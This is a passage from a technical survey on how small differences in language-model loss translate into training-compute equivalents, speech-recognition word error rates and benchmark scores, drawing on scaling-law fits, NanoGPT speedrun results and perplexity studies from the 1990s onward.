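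$$L = 1.69 + \frac{514.5}{C^{0.156}} + \frac{560.2}{C^{0.1512}}$$

The loss on this curve reaches 2 nats per token at about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, and only 0.31 nats of that loss is reducible. Cutting the loss by 0.1 bits from there takes about 5.2 times the compute, and cutting it by 0.01 bits takes about 16% more compute. Both figures are more than double those under the 2020 law.

The larger the reduction in loss, the more the two curves' compute estimates differ. Halving the reducible loss, which saves 0.155 nats or 0.22 bits per token, takes about 90 times the compute on the Chinchilla curve and 5.4 times on the 2020 curve. Removing all 0.31 nats would take 33 times the compute on the 2020 curve, while on the Chinchilla curve no amount is enough. The estimates differ because the 2020 curve depends on the percentage cut in total loss, which is 8% for a saving of 0.155 nats, while the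 Chinchilla curve has a floor and depends on the percentage cut in reducible loss, which is 50%. The Chinchilla exponent is about three times larger, so each percent takes less compute, but close to the floor this doesn't offset the larger percentage.

Newer fits that include a floor on the loss also imply that a small difference in bits corresponds to a large difference in training compute. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted loss against number of parameters for several model families, with a common floor of 0.458 bits per byte on web pages from August 2026.

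| Model family | Exponent for parameters | Parameters needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 0.313 | 9 times |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.253 | 15 times |
| Qwen 3 | 0.247 | 17 times |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.246 | 17 times |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.222 | 23 times |
| Pythia | 0.191 | 38 times |

These are multiples of parameters, and the multiple of compute can be larger. The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, so 38 times the parameters means about 38 times the compute. If a developer raises the number of training tokens in proportion to the parameters, compute grows as the square of the parameter count, and the 9 in the top row becomes about 84 times the compute.

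The estimated scale-up needed to close the gap between Kimi and DeepSeek in the previous section depends heavily on the choice of scaling law. If the floor were 0.593, Kimi's lead of 0.044 bits per byte would be half of DeepSeek's reducible loss. With the exponents in the table, closing that gap by scaling up DeepSeek's model would take 9 to 38 times the parameters. Under the 2020 law, it would take four times the compute. Neither figure estimates how much compute the two developers used, since their data and methods differed. A compute-equivalent is the compute needed to close a gap with the training recipe held fixed, and a better recipe may need much less.

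### Which curve to trust

Converting a difference in loss into compute can give different answers depending on the curve fitted to the losses. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text, with 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted several curves to the same losses. The best exponent for compute was 0.048, the same as in the 2020 law, when they forced the floor to stay low, and 0.074 when they let it rise. They prefer a curve with two power terms, a steep one that matters mostly at small scale and a shallow one that dominates later, because a single term doesn't fit the bend in the data.

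The last two columns below follow from their coefficients. The fourth column starts from their largest training run, which used about 220 petaflop-hours (8 × 10²⁰ operations), and the fifth extends each curve to 1,000 times that compute.

| Curve | Floor, nats per token | Exponent | Compute for a further 0.1 bits per token | Predicted loss at 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One term, low floor | 0.013 | 0.048 | 1.8 times | 1.79 |
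| One term, high floor | 1.046 | 0.074 | 1.9 times | 1.92 |
| Two terms | 0.106 | 0.211 and 0.030 | 2.1 times | 1.99 |

The floors differ by more than a nat, yet the compute needed to lower the loss by 0.1 bits hardly changes from curve to curve. The data determine how steeply the loss falls in the range where models have been trained, and a curve with a higher floor gets a larger exponent to match that slope. Beyond that range the curves diverge, and at 1,000 times the compute they differ by 0.2 nats, or 0.29 bits, per token. The floors also shouldn't be read as the entropy of text. A floor of 0.106 nats per token is about 0.04 bits per character, far below any estimate from Shannon's method.

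So for a small gap between models whose size and compute lie within the range of the data, the choice of curve matters little. It is safer still to skip the curve, train the same recipe with half the compute, and measure how much the loss rises. In the runs above, doubling the compute lowered the loss by about 0.1 bits per token. Taylor and McCoy's fit to WikiText-2 gave 0.296 bits for each doubling of parameters, so the slope has to be measured on the same kind of text as the gap.

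For a large gap, or for a model far beyond the fitted range, a law without a floor will probably underestimate the compute needed. A law with a floor is better in these cases, but its estimate depends on the floor, so it should be reported as a range over all the floors that fit the data. The floor and the exponent must come from the same fit. Combining Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 with the exponent of 0.048 would imply that a 0.1-bit improvement from 2 nats per token takes nearly 200 times the compute, which neither law supports.

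Fits without a floor are still common. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) cautions that fitting such a line is not always the same as fitting a power law, because a power law with a floor curves on that plot.

Extrapolation can work very well within a single recipe. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one model in its Delphi family, describes a forecast that the project registered before its largest training run. The developers predicted the run's final loss to within 0.2%, using only smaller models and 300 times less compute than the run. If the loss was near 2 nats per token, the error was about 0.006 bits, equivalent to 4% of the compute under the 2020 scaling law and 9% under Chinchilla's.

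Researchers disagree about whether an exponent from one recipe carries over to another. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from the mathematics of the architecture and that the data change only the coefficients. If model size and training text grow together in the best proportion, they expect the reducible loss to fall in proportion to compute to the power −1/6, so halving it would always take 64 times the compute. They show that this agrees with the losses of the Chinchilla and Farseer model families. Cagnetta and colleagues instead derive the exponent for training data from how fast the next token becomes more predictable with longer context and how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. On that theory, stories and encyclopedia articles have different exponents, and a conversion between loss and compute based on one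 collection of text would be wrong for another. Liu and Gore call their position a hypothesis that needs more testing, and so far a fit made on the data in question is the better guide.

### Comparing methods at a fixed loss

When developers compare two training methods, they can measure the compute-equivalent without assuming a scaling law. They train a model with each method until both models reach the same loss, then divide the compute one method used by the compute the other used. The ratio depends on which loss they pick.

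Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the architecture of current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. After they subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a threshold of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. They extrapolate a ratio of about 77 at the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017. The ratio grows with compute because the two architectures have different exponents, so no single number describes the transformer's advantage.

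Multiplying gains measured this way also doesn't give their combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7, but all the improvements together gave a gain of 7.9 times.

Ferbach and colleagues used the same approach for optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters at each step of training. Their new optimizer reached a given loss with up to 1.4 times less compute than AdamW, the usual choice. This advantage held or grew with model size, while that of Muon, another recent optimizer, shrank. They describe a factor of 1.4 as a 40% saving, but the saving is 29%, since the 40% is how much more compute AdamW needs than the new optimizer. At their largest scale, a factor of 1.4 corresponds to only about 0.05 bits per token, so a difference in loss that looks negligible can justify a change of method.

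The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Contestants all use eight Nvidia H100 processors and train on web text until the model's loss on held-out text falls to 3.28 nats (4.73 bits) per token. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) explains that this target is the estimated loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. According to *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026), a second track has a harder target of 2.92 nats.

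The first entry took 45 minutes. By February 2026 the record was 95.2 seconds, set by the AI research system that *Aster* (2026) describes. That is a 28-fold speedup in time, not in compute. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the changes behind each early record. Better learning rates and a new way of encoding word positions cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes, and the first version of Muon cut it to 24.9. Later, spreading Muon's work across the processors saved two minutes, and a newer version of PyTorch saved one. Those last two changes made the same training run faster without making the model learn more from each token.

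*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) removes this ambiguity by counting training steps instead of seconds. An AI agent may change only the optimizer and its settings, while the text, the model and the amount of text per step stay fixed. The starting setup reaches a loss of 3.28 nats in 3,325 steps, and reaching the same loss in fewer steps means that the model needed less text.

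At a loss of 3.28 nats per token, a gap of 0.001 nats corresponds to about 0.6% of the compute under the 2020 law. This conversion is useful for checking small gains in the contest. The optimizer in *Turbo-Muon* was faster per step but left the loss 0.0017 nats higher on average over ten runs. That gap is equivalent to about 1% of the whole run's compute, so the change helps only if it shortens the run by more than that. Averaging was necessary because chance alone can easily make two runs of the same recipe differ by more than this gap of 0.0025 bits.

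Developers sometimes set the exchange rate between loss and training time themselves. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) instructs an AI agent working on the speedrun to count each 0.001 nats below the target as roughly 20 seconds, down to a loss of 3.25. For a five-minute run, the 2020 law would put it at about two seconds. The 20-second rate is a scoring rule that pushes the agent to improve speed and loss together, so it isn't evidence of what the loss is worth.

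### Pricing a damaged model

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, use compute-equivalents to judge how much of a model they have captured. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, takes the numbers that a model has computed for a token at some point in the network and rewrites them as a combination of a few active units, called latents, from a very large set. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something recognisable. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original numbers from the active latents, but never exactly.

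Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents to reconstruct GPT-4's activations at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. To see how much the reconstruction errors mattered, they replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones and measured GPT-4's loss on text. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

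Earlier work reported the same kind of test as the fraction of loss recovered. Let $L_{\text{orig}}$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the rebuilt numbers, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ its loss when researchers replace the numbers with zeros. Then

$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

For the GPT-4 autoencoder this fraction is 98.2%, but setting the numbers to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the increase. Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss is 1.5 nats per token for the intact model and 11.5 for the zeroed one. The 1.8% that the autoencoder failed to recover would be 0.18 nats, or 0.26 bits, per token. Under the 2020 law, a rise from 1.5 to 1.68 nats is equivalent to cutting the training compute by about 90%.

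If zeroing raised the loss twice as much, the fraction recovered would rise to 99.1% even if the autoencoder stayed the same. The compute-equivalent wouldn't change, because it compares the patched model with weaker real models rather than with the zeroed one. Calculating it requires a curve of loss against compute for similar models, which OpenAI has for GPT-4 but most outside researchers don't.

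The 10% figure describes only average loss. A smaller model trained with a tenth of the compute has the usual weaknesses of small models, while the patched GPT-4 is worse wherever the autoencoder makes errors, so the two could fail on quite different tokens. Gao and colleagues also used contexts of only 64 tokens in all their experiments, so the figure is weak evidence of how the patched model would handle a long document.

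### The last few bits

Small gains near the floor can be useful even when their compute-equivalent makes them look not worth pursuing, since each gain takes more compute than the last. Henighan and colleagues found one such case. They trained models of increasing size to predict 32-by-32-pixel images one color value at a time, as a language model predicts tokens. They then replaced each model's final layer with a classifier and trained the model further to name the object in a picture.

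For models with more than about ten million parameters, the loss on predicting images flattened as it approached its floor. But the classification loss and error rate kept falling with model size along the same power law. Models of the same sizes that had not first learned to predict images began to overfit when trained to classify. Henighan and colleagues concluded that much of the important information about what a picture shows lies in the "last few bits" near the floor.

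This is less surprising given the sizes involved. On their fitted curve, going from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the image loss from 2.41 to 2.36 nats per color value, or about 2%. An image has 3,072 color values, so the saving is about 240 bits per image. Identifying which of the test's 1,000 kinds of object an image shows takes at most 10 bits. Most of the roughly 10,000 bits in an image describe texture and noise that no model could predict, and a 0.1% change in the loss could cover everything needed to recognise the object.

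The same argument applies to text in principle. The answer to a question may be a single token in a document of thousands, so a model can become much better at giving answers while its average loss barely changes. Further gains may therefore still be valuable when the loss is close to its floor.

The experiment doesn't show that small gains in text loss improve results on tasks, or which tasks would benefit. Henighan and colleagues had found no floor for language, so they could not run the same test on text. They also produced the gains by making the models larger, and a larger model may learn better features for classification for reasons that the image loss doesn't measure. A gain of the same size from a change in the data or the tokenizer might not improve classification.

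Another of their experiments supports the link between loss and ability a little more directly. They trained models of different sizes on generated mathematics problems and tested them on harder ones. Models with equal loss on the training problems did about equally well on the harder problems, whatever their size. In that experiment, loss alone predicted performance almost completely, as a compute-equivalent assumes. But the loss was measured only on the answers, and each problem had exactly one correct answer, so nearly all of the loss reflected error. Ordinary text also contains many tokens whose surprisal has no bearing on any task.

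## Perplexity and word errors in speech recognition

Speech recognition was the first field in which researchers could compare a gain in bits with a gain on a real task. Jelinek's group had introduced perplexity for speech recognition, and by the late 1990s several laboratories had run dozens of language models through the same recognizer and counted the word errors. Their figures are in bits per word. An English word with its space is about six bytes and a token about four, so 0.1 bits per token is roughly 0.15 bits per word.

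### How a recognizer uses a language model

A recognizer looks for the text that most probably lies behind a recording. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on two factors. An acoustic model estimates how probable the sound is if a given text was spoken, and a language model estimates how probable the text was before anyone heard the sound:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{sound}) \;\propto\; P(\text{sound} \mid \text{text})\; P(\text{text})^{C}$$

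In Bayes' rule, $C = 1$. In practice, engineers tune $C$ as a weight on the language model because the acoustic and language models' scores have very different ranges. An engineer commenting on the 2013 Language Log post *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* put the typical value at 12 to 16.

Suppose a speaker says "blue" and the recognizer must choose between "blue" and "blur". The sound favors "blur" by 3 bits and the weighted language model score favors "blue" by 5 bits, so the recognizer writes "blue". A language model that favored "blue" by 7 bits would have a lower perplexity but produce the same transcript. Saving bits reduces errors only where it changes which candidate the recognizer chooses.

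The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Lippmann (1997) describes this as the usual measure for dictation tests. If the speaker says "the water is so blue" and the recognizer writes "the water so blue too", one word is missing and one is added, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%.

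### What a bit bought

In May 2000 William Fisher of NIST, the American standards agency that ran the main speech-recognition tests, fitted a straight line to error rates. ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a teaching page from a speech research group, gives it as

$$\text{word error rate (\%)} \approx -12.37 + 6.48\,\log_2(\text{perplexity})$$

Each additional bit per word corresponds to a word error rate 6.48 percentage points higher, so 0.1 bits corresponds to about 0.65 points. Chen and Goodman (1999) found a similar rate of 5.4 points per bit for 20 models on recordings of broadcast news. All 20 predicted each word from the previous two and differed only in the amount of training text and in smoothing, the method of reserving probability for word sequences that the training text lacks. A mediocre smoothing method could be 0.2 bits per word worse than the best, which corresponds to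 about one more point of error.

Language Log reports an experiment by Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen that gives a much wider range of rates. They kept the acoustic model fixed and changed only the language model, using *Wall Street Journal* sentences with a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

| What the language model used | Cross-entropy, bits per word | Word error rate | Points of error per bit, from the row above |
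|---|---|---|---|
| The previous two words | 5.87 | 5.1% | |
| The previous word | 6.78 | 7.4% | 2.5 |
| Word frequencies only | 9.53 | 32.8% | 9.2 |
| Nothing (all words equally likely) | 12.28 | 69.2% | 13.2 |

Moving from one word of context to two reduced the bits per word by 0.91 and lowered the word error rate from 7.4% to 5.1%. At that ratio, a reduction of 0.1 bits lowers the error rate by about 0.25 percentage points, less than half of what Fisher's line gives.

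### Why the rates differ

One reason is that a recognizer with few errors has few left to remove. In Lee and Chen's results, the log odds of an error, $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$ for an error rate $w$, rise almost in a straight line with cross-entropy, by about 0.6 per bit. On that line, a bit changes the error rate by about $0.6\,w(1-w)$, which is 3 percentage points when the error rate is 5% and 15 points when it is 50%. The line is based on only four models, and Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, did not know whether it would hold for other recognizers. The number of errors left to remove can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and Goodman's error rates were between 34% and 52%, and a bit changed them by far less than 15 points.

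The sound also affects the error rate. ISIP lists typical perplexities and error rates for several standard tests, and the last column below shows what Fisher's line would predict for each.

| Task | Perplexity per word | Typical error rate | Fisher's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel queries | 12 | 4% | 11% |
| Spoken letters and digits | 36 | 8% | 21% |
| Resource Management (1,000-word vocabulary) | 60 | 4% | 26% |
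| *Wall Street Journal* | 200–250 | 15% | 37–39% |
| Broadcast news | 200–250 | 20% | 37–39% |
| Conversation | 100–150 | 30% | 31–34% |

The line is close only for conversation, which suggests that Fisher fitted it to that kind of speech. Conversation has a lower perplexity than newspaper text but twice the errors, because people slur words and run them together when they talk to each other. Letters and digits have a lower perplexity than Resource Management but also twice the errors, presumably because "B", "D" and "E" sound alike. In ISIP's view, performance depends mostly on whether the probable words are easy to confuse by ear.

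The way a recognizer applies its language model can also limit the gain. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, combined several improvements and cut perplexity by 38%, or 0.69 bits per word, compared with a standard model. Errors fell by only 8.9%, from about 10% of words to about 9%, or roughly 1.3 percentage points per bit. Goodman's models were used only to choose among 100 candidate transcripts that an older model had listed for each sentence. Even a perfect choice would have left 5.2% of the words wrong, and Goodman suspected that this setup accounted for much of the disappointing result.

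Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, offers a rule of thumb. A 5% reduction in perplexity usually makes no practical difference, a 10–20% reduction is noteworthy and usually helps the application somewhat, and a reduction of 30% or more is large and rare. In bits per word, these thresholds are about 0.07, 0.15 to 0.32, and 0.51. The rule doesn't predict how many errors a reduction will remove, which is sensible given how much the rates vary. Ten years later, Mikolov, Karafiat and colleagues, in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, halved perplexity with a mixture of neural networks, a reduction of one bit per word. Errors fell by about 18% on the *Wall Street Journal* and by about 5% on a much harder test, although the older model had much more training text in the harder test.

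### Models of one kind and models of several kinds

In *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* (1998), Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld found that word error rate tends to rise in a straight line with cross-entropy. The relation is weaker among models built with very different techniques. Chen and Goodman tested 20 n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it. These models differed only in smoothing and in the amount of training text, and their results fell very close to a straight line.

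One explanation for the nearly straight line is that a recognizer is more likely to miss a word to which its language model gave a low probability, and the chance of a miss rises roughly in proportion to the word's surprisal. Averaged over a text, the chance of a miss is the error rate and the surprisal is the cross-entropy, so the two are linearly related as well. This explanation works only if the same curve links surprisal to misses for every model compared. N-gram models trained on similar text share a curve because they fail in similar ways, but a different kind of model can have a different curve.

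A cache, for example, raises the probability of words that have occurred recently, since people tend to repeat themselves. In Goodman's tests, caching lowered perplexity more than any other single technique at small and medium amounts of training text, but it did not reduce word errors. A perplexity test fills the cache with the correct preceding words, whereas during recognition the cache holds the recognizer's own output, including its mistakes. When Goodman used correct text to tune the cache's influence, errors went up.

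A difference in bits therefore predicts the difference in word errors reliably between models of one family, tested on one kind of speech with one recognizer, but much less reliably between models of different families. The same pattern holds for large language models and their benchmark scores.

### Two models with the same perplexity

Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, built two language models with the same perplexity but different error rates. One was an ordinary model that used the previous two words. The other was a mixture of many small models, each specialized in a topic or style. Such mixtures usually had lower perplexity than ordinary models without making fewer errors, so Clarkson and Robinson trained this one on only 42% of the data to raise its perplexity to match. Both models had a perplexity of 134.4, or 7.07 bits per word,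 on broadcast news, but the word error rate was 37.9% with the ordinary model and 39.3% with the mixture.

Clarkson and Robinson then sorted the probabilities that each model gave the correct words into 100 ranges and counted how many fell in each. The two models' counts were almost identical. The difference between the models therefore had to come from how each one spread the remaining probability over the wrong words, which does not affect perplexity.

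Suppose the correct word is "blue" and two models both give it a probability of 0.1, a surprisal of 3.32 bits. The first gives 0.3 to "clear" and the second gives 0.3 to "blew". The sound rules out "clear", but "blew" sounds the same as "blue", so only the second model causes an error. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chelba, 2006) points out that developers train language models on correct sentences, whereas a recognizer needs them to distinguish a correct sentence from wrong ones that sound similar.

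Clarkson and Robinson tried to recover the missing information by taking 0.9 times the log-probability of the correct word and subtracting 0.1 times the entropy of the model's whole distribution over the next word. Entropy is larger when the probability is spread more evenly. Over 50 models, the correlation with word errors rose from 0.966 to 0.971, and one of the two rank correlations they computed, which compare only the order of the models, rose from 0.840 to 0.868. They then chose the weights inside their mixture models to optimize the new measure instead of perplexity. Errors fell in all four tests, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The improvement was statistically significant, but smaller than the 1.4-point difference between the two models with equal perplexity. Entropy doesn't take into account whether the words a model favors sound like the correct one.

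Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, scored each word by the difference between its log-probability and that of the most probable other word. They capped the difference at both ends, because increasing it when the word is already far enough ahead can't prevent an error. They tested the measure on models that combined a little text on the right subject with a lot of text from elsewhere. Perplexity had an absolute correlation with word accuracy of only 0.36 in a simulated recognizer and 0.59 on telephone conversations. The new measure reached 0.82 and 0.81.

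Those gains are probably smaller than they look, because Ito and colleagues chose the two caps to give the highest correlation on the same data, and the best values differed greatly between the tests. Their models were also close in quality, with accuracies within about five points of each other in the first test and two in the second. Correlations are usually lower when there is little variation. Clarkson and Robinson's 50 models varied much more, which helps explain why perplexity's correlation was above 0.95 there.

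Chelba proposed computing perplexity from the recognizer's own candidates, using the probability of each correct word given both the preceding words and the sound. This would count "blew" and ignore "clear". But it requires recordings and a run of the recognizer for every language model, so it loses the ease of computation that made perplexity attractive.

### Newer recognizers

Older recognizers had separate acoustic and language models. Many current ones are single neural networks trained to turn sound into text. They learn some language modeling from the transcripts, and developers may add an external language model. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, measured how much an external model still reduces errors. They used a relation that Klakow and Peters found in 2002, in which errors are proportional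 to perplexity raised to some power. Under this relation, each bit saved removes a fixed percentage of the errors. The table uses bits per token, and its last column is calculated from the fitted powers.

| Speech | Perplexity per token | Power | Errors removed by one bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks | below 50 | 0.267 | 17% |
| English audiobooks | above 50 | 0.092 | 6% |
| Spanish conversation and calls | below 450 | 0.046 | 3% |
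| Spanish conversation and calls | above 450 | 0.014 | 1% |

With the best external models, the word error rate on the audiobooks was about 3.8%. At that level, saving 0.1 bits per token removes about 1.8% of the errors. This lowers the error rate by 0.07 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the reduction that Fisher's line gives for 0.1 bits per word.

The external model helps less because the recognizer has already learned much of the same information. Zeineldeen and colleagues estimated that the language model inside one type of recognizer had a perplexity of 110 per token. External models with a perplexity above about 100 made almost no difference to it, while those below 100 reduced errors steadily. For the Spanish recognizer, the external training text was only about six times as long as the transcripts, against 80 times for the audiobooks, so it had less to add. When they limited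 a recognizer to 0.3 seconds of sound at a time, the external model became far more useful and cut errors from 40.8% to 18.1%, compared with a cut from 5.0% to 3.9% when the recognizer had the full recording.

They also changed perplexity without changing the order in which the model ranked candidates for the next word. They raised all of the model's probabilities to a power and rescaled them, which makes the model more or less confident. Perplexity per token ranged from 34 to 135, a difference of two bits, while the error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%. The weight $C$ in the recognizer is also a power applied to the language model's probability, so retuning it for each version largely undid the change.

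Perplexity predicted word errors poorly for large language models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen2 models had perplexities of 251 and 356 per word, against 54.5 for a model trained only on text for the audiobook test, but they still lowered the error rate from 5.02% to 4.29% and 4.42%. Treating a line break as the end of a sentence lowered the smaller Qwen2 model's cross-entropy by 1.09 bits per word but did not change any error rate. Further training on the audiobook text brought the Qwen2 models' perplexities close to that of the specialized model, but they made more errors than it did when they used their own tokenizer. With the recognizer's tokenizer, the smaller one matched the specialized model at 3.76% and the larger one reached 3.65%, the lowest in the comparison.

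## Perplexity and the benchmark scores of large models

Developers judge large language models mainly by their accuracy on benchmarks, the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. A lower loss usually goes with a better score, as it does with fewer word errors in speech recognition, and the relation is stronger among similar models. But as the loss falls, accuracy barely changes over some ranges and rises steeply over others, so the same gap in bits can make no difference on one benchmark and a difference of many points on another.

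### From loss to accuracy

Two steps connect a difference in perplexity to a difference in benchmark score. The first is from the loss on general text to the task loss, which is the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers, usually measured in bits per byte. A model with a lower loss on web pages tends to have a lower task loss too. But answers to science questions are a tiny part of web text, so one loss can improve without the other.

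The second step goes from task loss to accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, evaluators often compute the probability that the model gives each option and mark the question right if the correct option has the highest. The score therefore rises only when the correct option overtakes the others, and reductions in surprisal before or after that point don't affect it.

Different questions flip at different levels of loss. A weak model has flipped almost none of them and scores about as well as guessing, while a strong model has only a few hard or mislabeled questions left. In between, most of the questions flip over a fairly narrow range of loss, so the score traces an S-shaped curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a logistic function, which has this shape:

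$$\text{accuracy}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{\,k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $b$ is the score from guessing, $a$ is the difference between $b$ and the highest score a model can reach, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint and $k$ sets the steepness. Krajewski and colleagues treat such curves only as descriptions, because a benchmark's accuracy is an aggregate over many separate questions and so depends on which questions it contains.

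The table uses invented constants for a test with four options per question: $b$ = 25, $a$ = 70, $L_0$ = 0.7 bits per byte and $k$ = 10 per bit. Each row shows how a reduction of 0.05 bits per byte changes the score.

| Loss before, bits per byte | Loss after | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 1.25 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 28.3 | 30.3 | 2.0 |
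| 0.70 | 0.65 | 60.0 | 68.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 0.5 |

A saving of 0.05 bits per token is only about 0.0125 bits per byte, which would raise the benchmark score by about two points at the steepest part of this curve and have no measurable effect at either end.

### A straight line through many models

The strongest evidence that loss predicts scores comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They compared 31 public base models from different organizations, with different tokenizers, training data and architectures. For each of three areas, they collected recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on, measured the loss in bits per character, and compared it with the average score on several benchmarks. They gave every model at most 1,900 tokens of context, so longer context windows were no advantage. Over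 all three areas and 12 benchmarks, the correlation between loss and average score was −0.93, and scores typically differed from the fitted line by 3.1 points.

| Area | Text for the loss | Models in the fit | Correlation | Typical error, points | Points per 0.01 bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | 19 | −0.935 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
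| Coding | 98 million characters of mostly Python code | 28 | −0.937 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | 19 | −0.953 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The last column comes from refitting a line to the scores and losses that Huang and colleagues list for each model. A typical error of two or three points is small for benchmarks, since slightly rewording a prompt can move a score by about two points.

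The result depends on the choice of text. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared the mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or the knowledge scores with loss on code. Scores on MMLU, a test drawn largely from real examinations and textbooks, had a correlation of −0.890 with loss on web pages and −0.930 with loss on textbooks. The amount of text mattered less, and the correlation stopped improving at about three million characters.

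They also left out of the mathematics fit three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose scores lie 9 to 15 points above the line. These models assigned suspiciously high probabilities to even the least predictable words in two of the mathematics benchmarks, which suggests that their training data contained the problems. Excluding them raises the correlation, but the reason for excluding them doesn't depend on the fit. The line can also help identify models that may have trained on the test, since their scores would be far above what their loss predicts.

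Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found an equally simple relation in a more controlled setting. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens from a single collection. Some models trained on the text once, some trained on it many times, and some also trained on paraphrases of it written by another model. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on held-out text, in bits per byte, all the runs fell on one curve. A model that reached a given loss by training repeatedly on the same text was as accurate as a larger or smaller one that reached it with new text.

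Models this small score close to zero on harder benchmarks, such as school mathematics and short programs, so the curve for those benchmarks used the bits per byte of the correct answers. These runs also fell on one curve. All the models shared an architecture and a source of text, and averaging over benchmarks hides the differences between benchmarks. The result is therefore strong evidence about one training recipe but little evidence about models from different developers.

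### Turning a gap into points

Huang and colleagues' figures allow a worked conversion. For the five knowledge and common-sense benchmarks, the refitted line is

$$\text{score} \approx 139 - 139 \times (\text{bits per character})$$

The two constants agree by coincidence. Suppose model A needs 0.60 bits per character on the web pages and model B needs 0.58, a gap of about 0.08 bits per token. The line predicts scores of 55.6 for A and 58.4 for B, so B should lead by 2.8 points.

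Each model's real score is typically 1.9 points off the line. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the models is typically off by 1.9 × √2, or 2.7 points. B's predicted lead is therefore 2.8 points, give or take 2.7. If the errors follow a bell curve, B would score lower than A about 15% of the time. With a gap half as large, the predicted lead is 1.4 points and B would score lower about 30% of the time. The gap has to reach about 0.04 bits per character, or 0.15 bits per token, before the predicted lead is twice its typical error. The slope is also uncertain by about 20% in either direction, but for small gaps the errors of the individual models matter far more.

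Pairs of real models show both outcomes. Llama 2 7B averages 0.612 bits per character and Llama 2 70B averages 0.527, so the line predicts a lead of 11.8 points for the larger model, and its actual lead was 12.0. Mistral 7B averages 0.605 and Llama 2 13B averages 0.581, so the line predicts a lead of 3.3 points for the Llama model, but Mistral led by 1.4.

The conversion applies only to text, benchmarks and models like those used to derive it. The 19 models averaged between 48 and 63 points. The line reaches 100 points at 0.28 bits per character, which is below the whole range of floors that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted for recent web pages. It must flatten well before then if the benchmarks contain mislabeled questions. The conversion can't be used for the gap between two current frontier models. Even if it did apply to WikiText-2, Gemma 3 27B's lead of 0.026 bits per token over Mixtral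 8x7B would correspond to less than one point, a third of the typical error.

### Curves and sudden jumps

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, dispute that the relation is linear for code. They repeated Huang and colleagues' coding test with newer models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the tests were part of the problem, since base models often lose points for the format of an answer and some had seen test-like material in training. So they built a broader set of benchmarks that covered writing, repairing and explaining programs and predicting what they do, in several programming languages. They then gave every model the same brief training on 4,995 examples of correctly formatted answers.

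After that, the logarithm of the combined score fell along a nearly straight line as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956. A logarithmic fit had a typical error of 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line fitted to the scores. The two errors may not be on the same scale, because one fit predicts the score and the other its logarithm, so the evidence that the error halved is weaker than the evidence for the shape of the curve. Fits to a single kind of task were clearly worse than the fit to all of them, and the fit was worse for the database language SQL than for Python.

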